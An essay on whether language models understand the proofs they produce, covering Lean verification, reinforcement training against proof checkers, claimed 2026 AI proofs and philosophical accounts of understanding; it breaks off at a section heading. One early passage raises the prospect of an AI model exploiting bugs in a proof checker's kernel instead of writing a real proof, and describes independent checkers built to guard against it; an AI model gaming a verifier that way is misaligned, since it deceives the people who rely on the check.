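# What it would mean for a language model to understand a proof

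## Proofs, language models and what counts as understanding

A proof is an argument showing that a mathematical statement follows from stated assumptions. Most mathematicians think that a person can have a proof, and even check it line by line, without understanding it, and philosophers of mathematics have tried to say what such a person lacks. The question now also applies to language models, the neural networks behind systems such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT. These models write correct proofs of theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, in one case for 167 years. People disagree about whether the models understand those proofs, partly because nobody has fully established some of the relevant facts about the models, and partly because people use "understand", "the model" and "the proof" for several different things.

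### Informal and formal proof

Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, takes a small example from the Greek mathematician Diophantus. The number 5 is 2² + 1², the number 13 is 3² + 2², and their product, 65, is again a sum of two squares, 7² + 4². This always happens: if x and y are each a sum of two integer squares, then so is xy. The condition on x and y is the theorem's hypothesis, the thing it assumes. To prove the theorem, write x = a² + b² and y = c² + d² and observe that

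$$(a^2+b^2)(c^2+d^2) = (ac-bd)^2 + (ad+bc)^2.$$

Anyone who knows school algebra can confirm this by multiplying out both sides; on the right, the terms −2abcd and +2abcd cancel. This is an informal proof, which uses ordinary mathematical prose and leaves the routine parts to the reader.

A formal proof leaves nothing to the reader, because its author writes it in a language that a computer can check. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines it as a proof that has survived an exhaustive check at the level of the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is the proof checker most popular among mathematicians, and in Lean the identity above looks like this:

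```
theorem two_squares (a b c d : ℤ) :
    (a^2 + b^2) * (c^2 + d^2)
      = (a*c - b*d)^2 + (a*d + b*c)^2 := by
  ring
```

Everything before `:= by` is the statement. The proof is the single word `ring`, a command that makes Lean build a chain of steps from the basic laws of addition and multiplication. Lean's kernel, the small program that the rest of Lean relies on, then checks the chain.

Most theorems need proofs far longer than one word. The formal proof of Hales's theorem on the densest packing of spheres took about 20 work-years and fills some 500,000 lines. Authors can shorten the work by citing Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems already proved in Lean.

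Avigad describes a standard view that an informal proof is correct if and only if it properly warrants the belief that a formal proof exists. An obvious objection is that formal derivations can be enormously long and a single error ruins one, so it is hard to see how three pages of prose could assure anybody that one exists. Avigad replies that mathematicians become confident in a proof by understanding it, not by checking it formally. If he is right, a proof checker can now provide, without understanding, the confidence that mathematicians used to get from understanding a proof.

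A proof checker relies on a kernel, which is itself a program and may have bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recommends exporting each proof and running several independently written checkers on it, since two programs are unlikely to share a flaw. In 2026 AI models became very good at finding such flaws, and some people began to wonder whether a model might exploit one instead of writing the proof. Breitner has not seen an AI agent try this unless someone asked it to, but he still built a checker, con-leche, that comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

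A more ordinary danger is proving the wrong statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog of the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, has a two-line example. A Lean definition named after Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. In Lean, 0 is a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean would reject any proof of it, but the definition still compiles, and a reader who saw only that and the familiar name could easily be misled.

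Real cases are harder to spot. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, a little under half of them with Lean code. Buzzard found that for around 38 of those, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4.

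If the statement is right and every checker accepts the proof, then the theorem is true, given Lean's axioms. This doesn't show that anyone understands why it is true, which was Henri Poincaré's complaint about step-by-step checking more than a century ago. Checkers also don't distinguish proofs that teach more from proofs that teach less. For example, a kernel accepts both the algebraic proof of the theorem on sums of squares and a second proof Avigad gives, which uses the complex numbers a + bi with a and b integers. Define the norm of a + bi as a² + b². The norm of a product is the product of the norms, so a product of two sums of squares is also the norm of one of these numbers, and therefore a sum of two squares. The multiplication (a + bi)(c + di) = (ac − bd) + (ad + bc)i also shows where the odd-looking expressions in the identity come from, whereas in the algebraic proof they look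 like luck.

### How a language model produces a proof

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. In the first phase of training, an algorithm runs through a vast body of text, mathematics included, and adjusts the model's parameters so as to reduce

$$-\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

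which is small when the model gave high probability to the tokens that did in fact come next. To generate text, the system draws a token from the model's probabilities, appends it and repeats. Truth appears nowhere in that formula. A model that could track what follows from what would predict the next line of a proof better than one that could not, but so, up to a point, would a model that had picked up the habits of mathematical prose.

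Developers then train the model on problems whose answers a program can check: a number, say, or a Lean theorem with the kernel as judge. The model makes many attempts at each problem, and the training algorithm makes the sequences that passed more probable and the ones that failed less so. This does bring truth in, since a false step in Lean earns nothing. But the reward depends only on the verdict. An attempt that succeeds through a good idea and an attempt that succeeds by grinding through cases earn the same. (Informal proofs have no kernel. There developers have to rely on graders, often other models, and graders make mistakes.)

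A current model writes out its reasoning before answering, often at length. It can do only a limited amount of computation per token, so writing more tokens lets it do more. The tokens also store intermediate results. The model can try a lemma, find a counterexample and go back. How much of this reasoning outsiders can see varies. Anthropic published an annotated record of one Claude agent working on a research problem, where the visible working is in files of notes. The record omits the model's private reasoning and shows only how long each gap lasted.

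The last ingredient is repetition. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.01 and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one correct proof in k = 500 attempts is about 99.3%. Real attempts are not independent, since a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so this figure is too high. Still, a system with a checker to discard failed proofs can almost always deliver a correct one, even if its model fails 99 times in 100.

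Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes an 11-day run in which Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems on the way to the final one. According to Anthropic's longer account of the run, a team of Claude agents wrote the intermediate statements, checked one another's statements and proved them in parallel. Humans occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but they wrote no mathematics, and no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the goal.

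### What models had proved by December 2026

In October 2026, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, who all have a professional stake in formal proof, wrote in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that AI had become "remarkably good at proving theorems, both formally and informally". The two best-known results came within the next two months, and they look very different from each other.

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The hypothesis is that every non-trivial zero of this function has a real part of exactly 1/2, so that on a graph they all fall on one vertical line. This would put the tightest possible limit on the gap between the number of primes below a given size and the number mathematicians expect. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic,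 released a proof he had found with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper.

Confirmation came a day later. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers confirmed that the theorem proved is exactly Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted. They also confirmed that dozens of people had compiled the code and that several independent checkers, including con-leche, accept the proof. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) found that the proof's 175,187 modules compile without error and that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. So the proof is correct, but it is hard to read. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that a written version would run to about 60,000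 pages, and Alpöge himself bets that most of it will turn out to be unnecessary.

The invariant subspace problem, which is more technical, asks whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace other than zero and the whole space into itself. Such an operator is, roughly, a well-behaved linear transformation of a space with infinitely many dimensions in which lengths and angles make sense. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic released a proof that the answer is no, based on an operator Claude had built that has no such subspace. Antipov (2026) notes in *5 страниц против столетия исследований* that the argument takes five pages. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) rebuilt the Lean version of the proof from scratch and ran three kernels on it, all of which accepted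 it. The audit also confirmed that the formal statement concerns Hilbert spaces and not merely the wider class of Banach spaces, where mathematicians already had counterexamples.

An AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement about the same zeros, falls between the five pages, which a specialist can sit down and read, and the 17 million lines. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) singles it out because human experts had, unusually, worked through it.

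Many mathematicians worry about whether anyone will unpack these proofs. On 11 September 2026, before either of the two big results, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, issued a declaration. Tao (2026), one of the signatories, posted it in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The signatories accept that models can now solve major open problems, but they argue that solving problems is only a "tool and proxy" for the real goal, conceptual understanding. The proxy used to be a good one because solving a famous problem was a sure sign of new insight, and a long process of talks and simplifications then turned that insight into something a student could learn from a textbook. If a company can get the solution without the rest of the process, the solution is no longer evidence that the rest has happened.

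The medallists fear for human mathematicians' understanding. They do not say that the models lack understanding, and their argument would stand even if the models had plenty of it. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, answered them in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but holds that what counts as understanding, and even as a valid proof, has changed before and will change again. It may take many mathematicians working together to interpret what an AI system produces, as it already did for the longest human proofs.

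De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, instead build understanding into the definition of proof. For them, a proof must be shareable and intelligible and give insight to human beings, so 17 million lines of Lean are not a proof of anything. That definition is possible, but with it, the answer to "Can there be a proof that nobody understands?" is no before anyone has looked at a case, and we need a new word for what the checkers accepted. It is more useful to keep "proof" for the argument and treat understanding separately.

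### Which system, which target, and evidence of what

*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026), a review by two cognitive scientists, a philosopher and a computer scientist, is the most careful attempt to sort out claims that a machine understands something. They treat understanding as a relation between a system S and a target T, and they ask anyone who makes such a claim to specify both. They don't defend any single account of the relation.

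The system can be a whole class, such as language models in general, or one trained model with its parameters fixed. It can also be a trained model with access to tools, in this case files and a proof checker, or a larger unit made up of several models, their tools and perhaps a person. In a larger unit, the understanding need not reside in any one part. The choice of system matters because "It can prove the theorem" may be true of a model with a checker and 500 tries but false of the same model alone, which fails 99 times in 100.

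The Riemann proof raises the same difficulty, but here the system includes a person. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarizes Alpöge's account, in which he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. If anything understood the proof as it developed, the best candidate may be Alpöge and Claude together.

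A claim of understanding should also specify what is understood. Someone can understand a theorem, in the sense of knowing what it says and what it is good for, without knowing how to prove it. Understanding a particular proof takes more, and understanding its method requires something different, since a method applies to other problems. Descriptions of Claude's work on Fermat's Last Theorem can mislead by blurring these distinctions. Xena's *FLT* (2026) identifies the argument that Claude formalized as a 1995 exposition of the proof by Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor. Claude had to fill in every detail of this known argument, which surely calls for some grasp of the steps, but it did not have to find the argument itself.

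Researchers usually measure a model's performance on some test and then say what it understands. Chen and colleagues point out that this can mean two things. Performing well may be what understanding is, or it may only be evidence of understanding, which consists in something else. They illustrate the difference with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time.

The program LOOK-UP stores a finite table of observed distances that an object has fallen after given times, while the program EQUATION computes the distance from Newton's laws as d = ½gt². On one test LOOK-UP gives the right answer on 83% of the inputs and EQUATION on only 76%, because the observations include the effect of air resistance and the formula ignores it. Two scientists accept these facts but disagree about which program understands more, and no further test score will settle their dispute.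 Dr Benchmark thinks that test performance at least partly constitutes understanding, and so ranks LOOK-UP higher. Dr Decode thinks that understanding depends on what the program has inside, and that the score is only indirect evidence of it. On this view EQUATION ranks higher, because it captures something about how distance depends on time that is at best implicit in the table.

Dr Decode holds what Chen and colleagues call a model-based account, in which understanding means having the right internal representations or algorithms. ("Model" here means a model of the thing being understood, such as falling bodies, not a language model.) The account easily explains what LOOK-UP lacks. Its weakness is that a representation may exist inside a system without affecting the system's behavior. We would hesitate to say that a person understands Newton's law of gravitation if they regularly misapplied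 it, even if a scan showed the law encoded in their brain.

On an ability-based account, understanding consists in what a system can do. This resembles Dr Benchmark's position, but whether it favours LOOK-UP depends on which abilities count. If the table has entries only for whole seconds and both programs are asked about a fall of 2.5 seconds, EQUATION returns about 30.6 metres and LOOK-UP returns nothing. Anyone who counts performance on new cases can therefore side with Dr Decode about this pair without looking inside either program. The accounts lead to different conclusions again if the table is so large that it covers every case anyone could ask about, like the machine the philosopher Ned Block imagined. The practical difficulty for an ability-based account is that every actual test is finite, so somebody has to decide how general an ability the results support.

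The example changes in one respect when applied to mathematics. Number theory has no equivalent of air resistance, so a table can at best match a correct rule, and only on the cases it contains. The proofs of November and December 2026 rule out the crudest version of LOOK-UP, a store of finished proofs, because nobody had proved those theorems before. They leave open a subtler version in which a system recombines stored techniques until a checker accepts the result. An accepted proof is also only one item on a test, however hard that item is. Dr Benchmark already counts it towards understanding, but Dr Decode would want to know what happened inside the system that produced it.

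Chen and colleagues allow two further requirements that can be added to either account. One is experience, since understanding may have to feel like something. Mathematicians report such a feeling, and Avigad writes that his second proof of the sum-of-squares theorem typically induces an "aha moment". But people often feel that they understand when they do not, so the feeling is a poor guide even in humans, and there is no accepted way to measure it in a machine.

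The other requirement, history, is that the representation or ability must have come about through the right causal connection with its target. An image classifier's category 949 concerns strawberries because its training pictures were pictures of strawberries. This requirement is hard to apply to mathematics because the number 13, unlike the strawberries in a photograph, doesn't cause anything. The connection would have to run through what mathematicians have written, or through how the system obtained the particular proof. If one model then worked out a five-page proof and another printed the same five pages from memory, only the first would meet the requirement.

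## Understanding a proof as having abilities and as reconstructing its plan

In 1908 Henri Poincaré asked whether understanding a proof consists in checking that each step is correct in turn. He thought it does for some people, but that most also want to know why the steps come in this order rather than another. While the order still seems to them "engendered by caprice", they don't believe they have understood the proof. Bourbaki, a group of mathematicians who published under one name, similarly wrote in 1950 that a reader who has only verified the deductions, without looking for the ideas that led someone to choose this chain of them, has not really understood the proof. Hamami and Morris (2024) start from these two remarks in *Understanding in mathematics*.

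Hamami and Morris pick a proof, published by James McKay in 1959, that is easy to check but hard to understand. It is about groups, which are sets with an associative multiplication, an identity element 1 and an inverse for every element. For example, the six symmetries of an equilateral triangle form a group if multiplying two symmetries means performing one after the other. McKay's version of Cauchy's theorem is that if a group G has n elements and a prime p divides n, then the number of solutions of xᵖ = 1 in G is a multiple of p.

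To prove it, take the set S of all lists (a₁, …, aₚ) of elements of G whose product is 1. The first p − 1 entries are free and determine the last one, so S has nᵖ⁻¹ members. Moving the first entry of a list to the end produces another list in S. If the entries are all equal, this changes nothing. If they are not, repeating the move produces p different lists, because p is prime. Let r be the number of solutions of xᵖ = 1, which is also the number of lists whose entries are all equal. The other lists fall into s families of p lists each. Counting S both ways gives

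$$r + sp = n^{p-1}.$$

Since p divides n, it divides the right-hand side. It also divides sp, so it divides r. For the triangle and p = 3, S has 36 members, r is 3 (counting doing nothing and the two rotations), and s is 11.

A careful reader can check every line of this proof without knowing where S came from or how McKay thought of counting it twice.

### Understanding as a set of abilities

Avigad starts from how people explain what they mean when they say that someone understands. A teacher who is asked what it means for a student to understand complex analysis will probably describe problems the student can solve and theorems she can state and apply. A historian who says that a result advanced our understanding of an old problem will explain this by describing what people could do with the result. Avigad concludes that understanding consists of having abilities to reason.

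He had already given details for proofs in 2008, listing eleven abilities that we may have in mind when we say someone understands a particular proof. McKay's proof is a convenient example to apply them to.

Two of the abilities, answering a sceptic who doubts a step and recasting the proof in different terms, require command of the argument itself. A sceptic would probably doubt that a list whose entries are not all equal has p different rotations. The reply is that if rotating the list by k places left it unchanged, for some k between 1 and p − 1, then rotating it by 2k, 3k and so on would too. Because p is prime, one of these rotations is the same as rotating by one place, and a list unchanged by that has all its entries equal. Recasting the proof could mean stating it in terms of group actions, as textbooks usually do.

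Three more abilities require a sense of the proof's overall structure: giving an outline, telling the key points from the routine ones, and motivating the proof, which means explaining why certain steps were to be expected. An outline of McKay's proof might be "count one set in two ways and look at the remainders on division by p". The choice of the set S is the key point, and counting its nᵖ⁻¹ elements is routine. Few people could motivate the choice of S on a first reading.

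Avigad also expects someone who understands a proof to be able to connect it with particular cases by giving natural examples, calculating a quantity or describing an object that the theorem guarantees, or drawing a diagram. The triangle and its numbers 3, 11 and 36 would be enough for the examples and the calculation.

The last three abilities go beyond the proof as written. One is to see the proof as an adaptation of a known proof of something simpler. Another is to say where the proof uses each hypothesis, and perhaps what goes wrong without it. McKay's proof uses the primality of p only in the claim about rotations. That claim fails with 4 in place of p, since a list of the form (a, b, a, b) has just two rotations. The theorem still holds for 4, though, because Frobenius proved by other means that if 4 divides n then the number of solutions of x⁴ = 1 is a multiple of 4.

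The remaining ability is to generalize, or to weaken the hypotheses and the conclusion together. If p does not divide n, then x = 1 is the only solution of xᵖ = 1, so r is 1 and the equation becomes 1 + sp = nᵖ⁻¹. This is Fermat's little theorem, a result about whole numbers: nᵖ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 when divided by p. Someone who notices this has learned more from McKay's half-page proof than someone who can only defend each line.

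Avigad's list ends with "and so on", and he clearly doesn't mean it to be complete. In 2026 he adds that understanding a proof also involves being able to discover it and others like it, an ability directly relevant to the language models of that year.

He also argues that a theory of understanding only has to describe abilities and explain why we value them. We ascribe understanding to students, experts and whole research communities, and in each case we justify this by saying what they can do. How a brain, a search algorithm or a neural network implements those abilities is a question for cognitive scientists and computer scientists.

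Avigad says that his view is closer to accounts based on internal representations, such as Dr Decode's, than to Dr Benchmark's position, which it resembles at first. This is because he thinks abilities have structure. For example, adding numbers of several digits requires the ability to add single digits and to keep track of place value. He thinks the natural way to describe this structure is to treat an ability as the specification of a method, or a family of methods, that calls on other methods as subroutines. Two systems that give the same sums might then build the skill from different abilities.

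On Avigad's account, we can't deny that a neural network understands a proof just because it consists of numerical weights or acquired its abilities through training rather than study. But writing out a correct proof is not enough for understanding. A model that produced McKay's proof but could not state what happens when p doesn't divide n would have a rather thin understanding of it. Avigad's theory leaves out implementation, but his argument gives no reason to ignore it as evidence. Knowing how a network computes its answers could help us judge whether an ability extends to untested cases.

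### The plan of a proof

A list of abilities describes what people can do once they understand a proof, but Hamami and Morris want to know how people come to understand it. They propose that an agent understands a proof if and only if she has been able to rationally reconstruct the plan behind it.

This notion of a plan comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman. A plan begins with one intention, such as going to Paris for the summer, and grows as the planner works out more specific intentions through what Bratman calls practical reasoning, which is reasoning about what to do. The plan of a proof contains two kinds of intention. The prover can carry out an intention to infer directly, by making a deduction, but an intention to show needs a subplan. Together these intentions form an ordered tree. The root is the intention to show the theorem, and the branches under any intention to show are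 the subplan that practical reasoning produced for it.

Their example is the theorem that n² + 3n is even for every integer n. If n is even, write n = 2k. Then n² + 3n = (2k)² + 3(2k) = 2(2k² + 3k), which is even. If n is odd, write n = 2k + 1. Then n² + 3n = (2k + 1)² + 3(2k + 1) = 2(2k² + 5k + 2), which is even again. The full tree looks like this:

```
SHOW n² + 3n is even, given that n is an integer
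├─ SHOW it is even, given that n is even
│  ├─ INFER n = 2k for some integer k
│  └─ SHOW it is even, given that n = 2k
│     ├─ INFER n² + 3n = (2k)² + 3(2k)
│     └─ SHOW it is even, given that equation
│        ├─ INFER n² + 3n = 2(2k² + 3k)
│        └─ INFER n² + 3n is even
├─ SHOW it is even, given that n is odd
│  ├─ INFER n = 2k + 1 for some integer k
│  └─ SHOW it is even, given that n = 2k + 1
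│     ├─ INFER n² + 3n = (2k + 1)² + 3(2k + 1)
│     └─ SHOW it is even, given that equation
│        ├─ INFER n² + 3n = 2(2k² + 5k + 2)
│        └─ INFER n² + 3n is even
└─ INFER n² + 3n is even for every integer n
```

The nine INFER lines, read from top to bottom, are the deductions of the written proof, and someone who only wants to verify it can ignore the other lines. The seven SHOW lines record what each deduction is for. The order of planning also differs from the order of the text, since the last inference, which combines the two cases, belongs to the first subplan the prover makes.

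Reconstructing the plan has two parts. In the tracking part, the reader recovers the tree from the written proof by working out which aim each step serves. In the rationality part, she uses her own reasoning to get from each SHOW line to the lines beneath it. At the root of this tree, she has to see why anyone would treat even and odd numbers separately. The only reason here is that this is a well-known way to prove something about all integers. The other six decisions are algebra done to find a factor of 2.

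Different proofs of the same theorem can have different plans. One could also write n² + 3n as n(n + 3) and observe that n and n + 3 differ by an odd number, so one of them is even. This proof has a different tree, and somebody could understand either proof without having thought of the other.

In McKay's proof the tracking is not too hard once the reader has reached the end. The top-level subplan is to show that S has nᵖ⁻¹ members, show that it has r + sp members, equate the two and infer that p divides r. But the puzzled reader lacks any reasoning that leads from the theorem to this subplan. As Hamami and Morris point out, McKay supplied it in a few lines before the proof. When p = 2, each of the n rows of G's multiplication table contains the element 1 exactly once. A 1 on the diagonal marks a solution of x² = 1, and the 1s off the diagonal come in pairs, because ab = 1 implies ba = 1.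 So if n is even, the number of 1s on the diagonal is even too. The table for the triangle's symmetries has six 1s. Four are on the diagonal, for doing nothing and for the three reflections, and the two rotations account for the other pair.

Now S looks much less arbitrary. It generalises the set of places where a 1 appears in the table from pairs of elements to lists of p elements, and rotating a list generalises the swap from ab to ba. Hamami and Morris count this in favour of their account, because the questions that trouble the reader are the ones somebody trying to rebuild the plan would ask, and the same piece of information answers both. This is only one case, and they chose it, but the diagnosis is more precise than "she doesn't really get it".

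The tree also lets Hamami and Morris say which part of a proof someone fails to understand. They propose to measure degrees of understanding by the proportion of the plan the person has reconstructed, but the raw proportion can mislead. A reader of the n² + 3n proof who could account for everything except the split into even and odd would have six decisions out of seven, but would be missing the only idea in the proof. Hamami and Morris allow extra weight for decisions that take harder reasoning. That would help with McKay's proof but not with this one, because the split matters more than the other decisions but isn't difficult.

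Hamami and Morris see Avigad's account as compatible with theirs, since he describes the state of understanding and they describe the process that leads to it. But they don't accept all eleven abilities as parts of understanding a proof. They assign five to the plan: giving an outline, picking out the key points, motivating the steps, saying where the hypotheses are used, and seeing the proof as related to a simpler one. They assign two more, answering sceptics and generalizing, to verification. They attribute recasting the proof, giving examples, calculating and drawing diagrams to general mathematical proficiency, which may depend on understanding the proof but isn't the same thing.

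The treatment of generalizing is hard to accept. A person can verify McKay's proof line by line without suspecting that it contains Fermat's little theorem, and finding the theorem there seems to take exactly the kind of insight Bourbaki had in mind. By contrast, finding where a proof uses its hypotheses is partly mechanical, since anyone can delete a hypothesis from a Lean proof and see which steps the checker rejects. Hamami and Morris also do not require a reader to know what would follow if parts of the proof were different, although they expect experts to know it. Other philosophers, including Stephen Grimm, consider that knowledge central to understanding.

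Hamami and Morris also discuss proofs by language models, but they ask whether people can understand these proofs, not whether the models do. Their example is a proof by NaturalProver, a 2022 system, that the absolute value of a sum of complex numbers is at most the sum of their absolute values. The proof uses induction. Hamami and Morris presume that no planning lay behind the text, but they suggest that a reader can still understand it in the usual way by treating it as the work of a rational planner. This works well enough, though not perfectly, because two lines of the final calculation only repeat the line before, and a planner would have had no reason to include them.

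We now have less reason to presume that models don't plan. In Anthropic's run on Fermat's Last Theorem, the agents wrote down intermediate statements and then proved them, which from the outside looks very much like a tree of intentions to show.

### Are the abilities the understanding, or only signs of it?

Delarivière and Van Kerkhove (2021), in *The Mark of Understanding*, argue that to understand something is to have enough of the abilities appropriate to it in a given context. This is their reply to an obvious objection to Avigad's list, that it gives signs of understanding without defining it, like defining measles as a fever and a rash. They hold that, unlike with measles, there is nothing further to define.

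The main opponents of the ability view hold that understanding is a mental state, perhaps a good mental representation, and that abilities are its effects. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove object that nobody can look into another person's mind, so if understanding were a private state, we could not tell whether Euclid understood geometry. This argument is much weaker for language models, because researchers can record and alter a network's internal states.

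Their better argument does not depend on privacy. Even if we could see every mental state, we would have to decide which of them count as understanding that √2 is irrational, and we could decide only by considering what each state enables a person to do. If someone with extreme competence turned out to have states quite unlike the ones we expected, we would add her states to the acceptable ones rather than tell her that she had failed to understand.

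This seems right about how we would find out which states matter, but it doesn't quite prove that abilities are all there is to understanding. People first identified gold by how it looks and behaves, but chemists now reject a sample that passes the familiar tests if its atoms have the wrong number of protons. A defender of mental states can say that abilities are likewise how we recognize understanding before we know its structure. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove would answer that the abilities are what we value in understanding, and that nobody does mathematics in order to get into a particular state.

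A second complaint is that understanding, luck and rote learning can all produce the same performance, so the difference must lie somewhere behind the performance. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove reply that it lies in other performances. An ability concerns what somebody would do across a range of circumstances, including many that never arise. A lucky guesser would fail in most of them. Someone who has memorized McKay's proof can recite it, but can't repair a faulty version, put it in other words or say what changes when the hypotheses change. Blind rule-followers fail in cases the rule doesn't cover. All of these people have genuine successes, but their many failures in other circumstances count against their having understood.

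The reply works because rote learners do fail. But it doesn't let Delarivière and Van Kerkhove exclude Ned Block's imaginary machine, which stores an answer to everything anyone could ask, and they may not want to exclude it. They write that if a subject displays the whole range of relevant abilities, it becomes hard to explain why the subject should not count as understanding. Avigad could perhaps deny that the machine understands, because he thinks of abilities as methods built out of other methods, and looking up an answer doesn't use any of the methods for working it out.

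Delarivière and Van Kerkhove say that no single list of abilities is the right one, because the relevant abilities vary with the subject and with the purposes of the people who study it. Their account leaves open what counts as "enough" and "appropriate", so people who disagree about a model may be filling in those terms differently. An engineer who maintains a library of Lean proofs may be content if the model can repair a proof after somebody changes a definition, while a teacher would want it to motivate the steps. Both could be correct about the same model, and they would then do better to say which abilities they mean than to argue about the word "understand".

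Stuart argues in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding* that understanding requires skills rather than abilities. Skills, unlike abilities, are specific to a task, learnable and partly under the control of whoever has them, and he adds that the possessor must be responsible for having them. For a language model, this would raise the question of whether the model or its developers deserve the credit for what it can do. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove see no deep difference here. They argue that when we interview someone for a job, we want to know whether she will do the work well and at the right moments, and that a mere disposition differs from a power only in degree.

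### Proofs that nobody planned

A program could write out every possible string of Lean code in order of length and stop when the kernel accepts one as a proof that n² + 3n is always even. The program would never have intended to separate even numbers from odd ones, but if the accepted string happens to encode the argument by cases, a reader can draw the same tree for it as before.

Hamami and Morris accept this. Mathematicians have found proofs partly by luck, or by following a faulty plan, and others have understood them later. Some of Euler's and Gauss's proofs in number theory anticipated group-theoretic methods that did not yet exist, so later readers could give them rational plans that Euler and Gauss could not have conceived. A reviewer suggested to Hamami and Morris that it may be better in such cases to speak of "grasping a viable plan" than of reconstructing one, and they agree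 that this has advantages. A proof found by blind search can therefore have a plan in the sense that matters to its readers, even though the plan was not used to find it.

So every valid proof has at least one such tree, with the theorem at the root and every deduction directly beneath it. Whether anybody can understand the proof then depends on the rationality part, that is, whether a reader can find reasons for the choices, and sometimes there may be few to find. Avigad mentions combinatorics proofs that were produced by programs called satisfiability solvers and take up terabytes. People can understand the top of such a proof, where someone turned the problem into a huge logical formula and used a solver to show that nothing satisfies it. But there may be nothing to understand about a step a billion lines further down except that the search went that way.

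The 17 million lines on the Riemann hypothesis may be a mixture. A Lean file records which earlier results each theorem relies on, so a program could do much of the tracking. But the file need not record why anyone chose those results. If Alpöge is right that most of the proof will turn out to be unnecessary, a rational reconstruction will leave most of it out, and readers will eventually understand a different, shorter proof.

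A reader who treats the blind program's output as the work of a planner will understand it just as well as if a planner had written it, so we can't use the as-if approach to learn whether the writer planned. Specialists who come to understand the five-page paper on the invariant subspace problem, for example, will not have learned whether Claude planned it. Hamami and Morris note that readers who don't know who wrote a proof can judge only whether a proposed plan is rational, not whether it was the author's. Readers of a model's proof are often in that position, because they can't see the reasoning that came before it.

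Hamami and Morris's condition for understanding a proof applies to its writer as it does to anyone else. The writer can meet it by planning the proof or by working out a plan afterwards, so a model that hit on a proof after submitting 500 attempts to a checker could still come to understand it by studying what it had written.

It is hard to tell whether a language model has reconstructed a proof's plan, because mathematical papers often describe plans and a model can learn to write similar descriptions without doing the reasoning. Hamami and Morris require the agent to get from each aim to its subplan by her own practical reasoning. An outsider can judge this only by what the reasoning enables her to do, so testing for a plan means testing for abilities. One could change the aim and see whether the plan changes to suit it. In an attempted proof that n² + 2n is always even, the even case works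 but the odd case fails, because the claim is false. To prove that n³ − n is always divisible by 3, it makes sense to use three cases, according to the remainder when n is divided by 3. A system that had reasoned its way to the split between even and odd should see why three cases are now better than two, whereas one that had only picked up the habit of beginning such proofs with "If n is even" might well begin this one in the same way.

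## What-if questions about truths that could not be otherwise

Asking whether a plan would change if its aim changed is one case of a wider idea about understanding, which philosophers developed for causes before anyone applied it to proofs. The best-known version is in James Woodward's 2003 book *Making Things Happen*. In his view, explaining an outcome means showing how it would have changed if the conditions behind it had been different. Such an explanation combines a generalization, which links the values of a variable X to the values of a variable Y, with the statement that X has the value x. Together they imply that Y has the value y. The generalization also gives the other values Y would take if someone intervened on X.

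An intervention, in Woodward's sense, is a change to X that can affect Y only through X. Considering interventions helps rule out some false explanations. A barometer's reading drops before a storm, but if you push the needle down with a finger, no storm follows, so the reading doesn't explain the storm.

Grimm makes a similar claim in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*. In his example, adapted from Duncan Pritchard, a fire chief tells a boy that faulty wiring caused the fire that burned down his house. If the boy merely accepts this and repeats it, he has learned a true proposition but may understand nothing. If he also grasps that the house would still be standing had the wiring been sound, he partly understands why it burned down. The chief understands more because he also knows what about the wiring started the fire, so he can answer more questions about what would have happened in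 other circumstances. Grimm concludes that understanding comes in degrees.

Grimm doesn't limit the account to causes in the ordinary sense. A painting may be beautiful because of its colours, although the colours didn't push or pull anything. He requires only that one thing depends on another, which seems to leave room for mathematics.

Alison Hills describes understanding why as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why p is true, where the reason is q, can follow another person's explanation of p and give one in her own words. She can also infer p from q and cite q when asked why p is true, and she can do both in similar cases with a different conclusion and reason. In one example, Hills supposes that eating meat is wrong because modern farming makes animals suffer. A person who believes this only because a reliable authority said so might not know what to say about eating fish,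 or animals kept in better conditions. Sullivan, in *Understanding*, accepts that understanding why involves abilities, but argues that they are the kind involved in ordinary knowledge of facts rather than practical know-how.

### The objection from necessity

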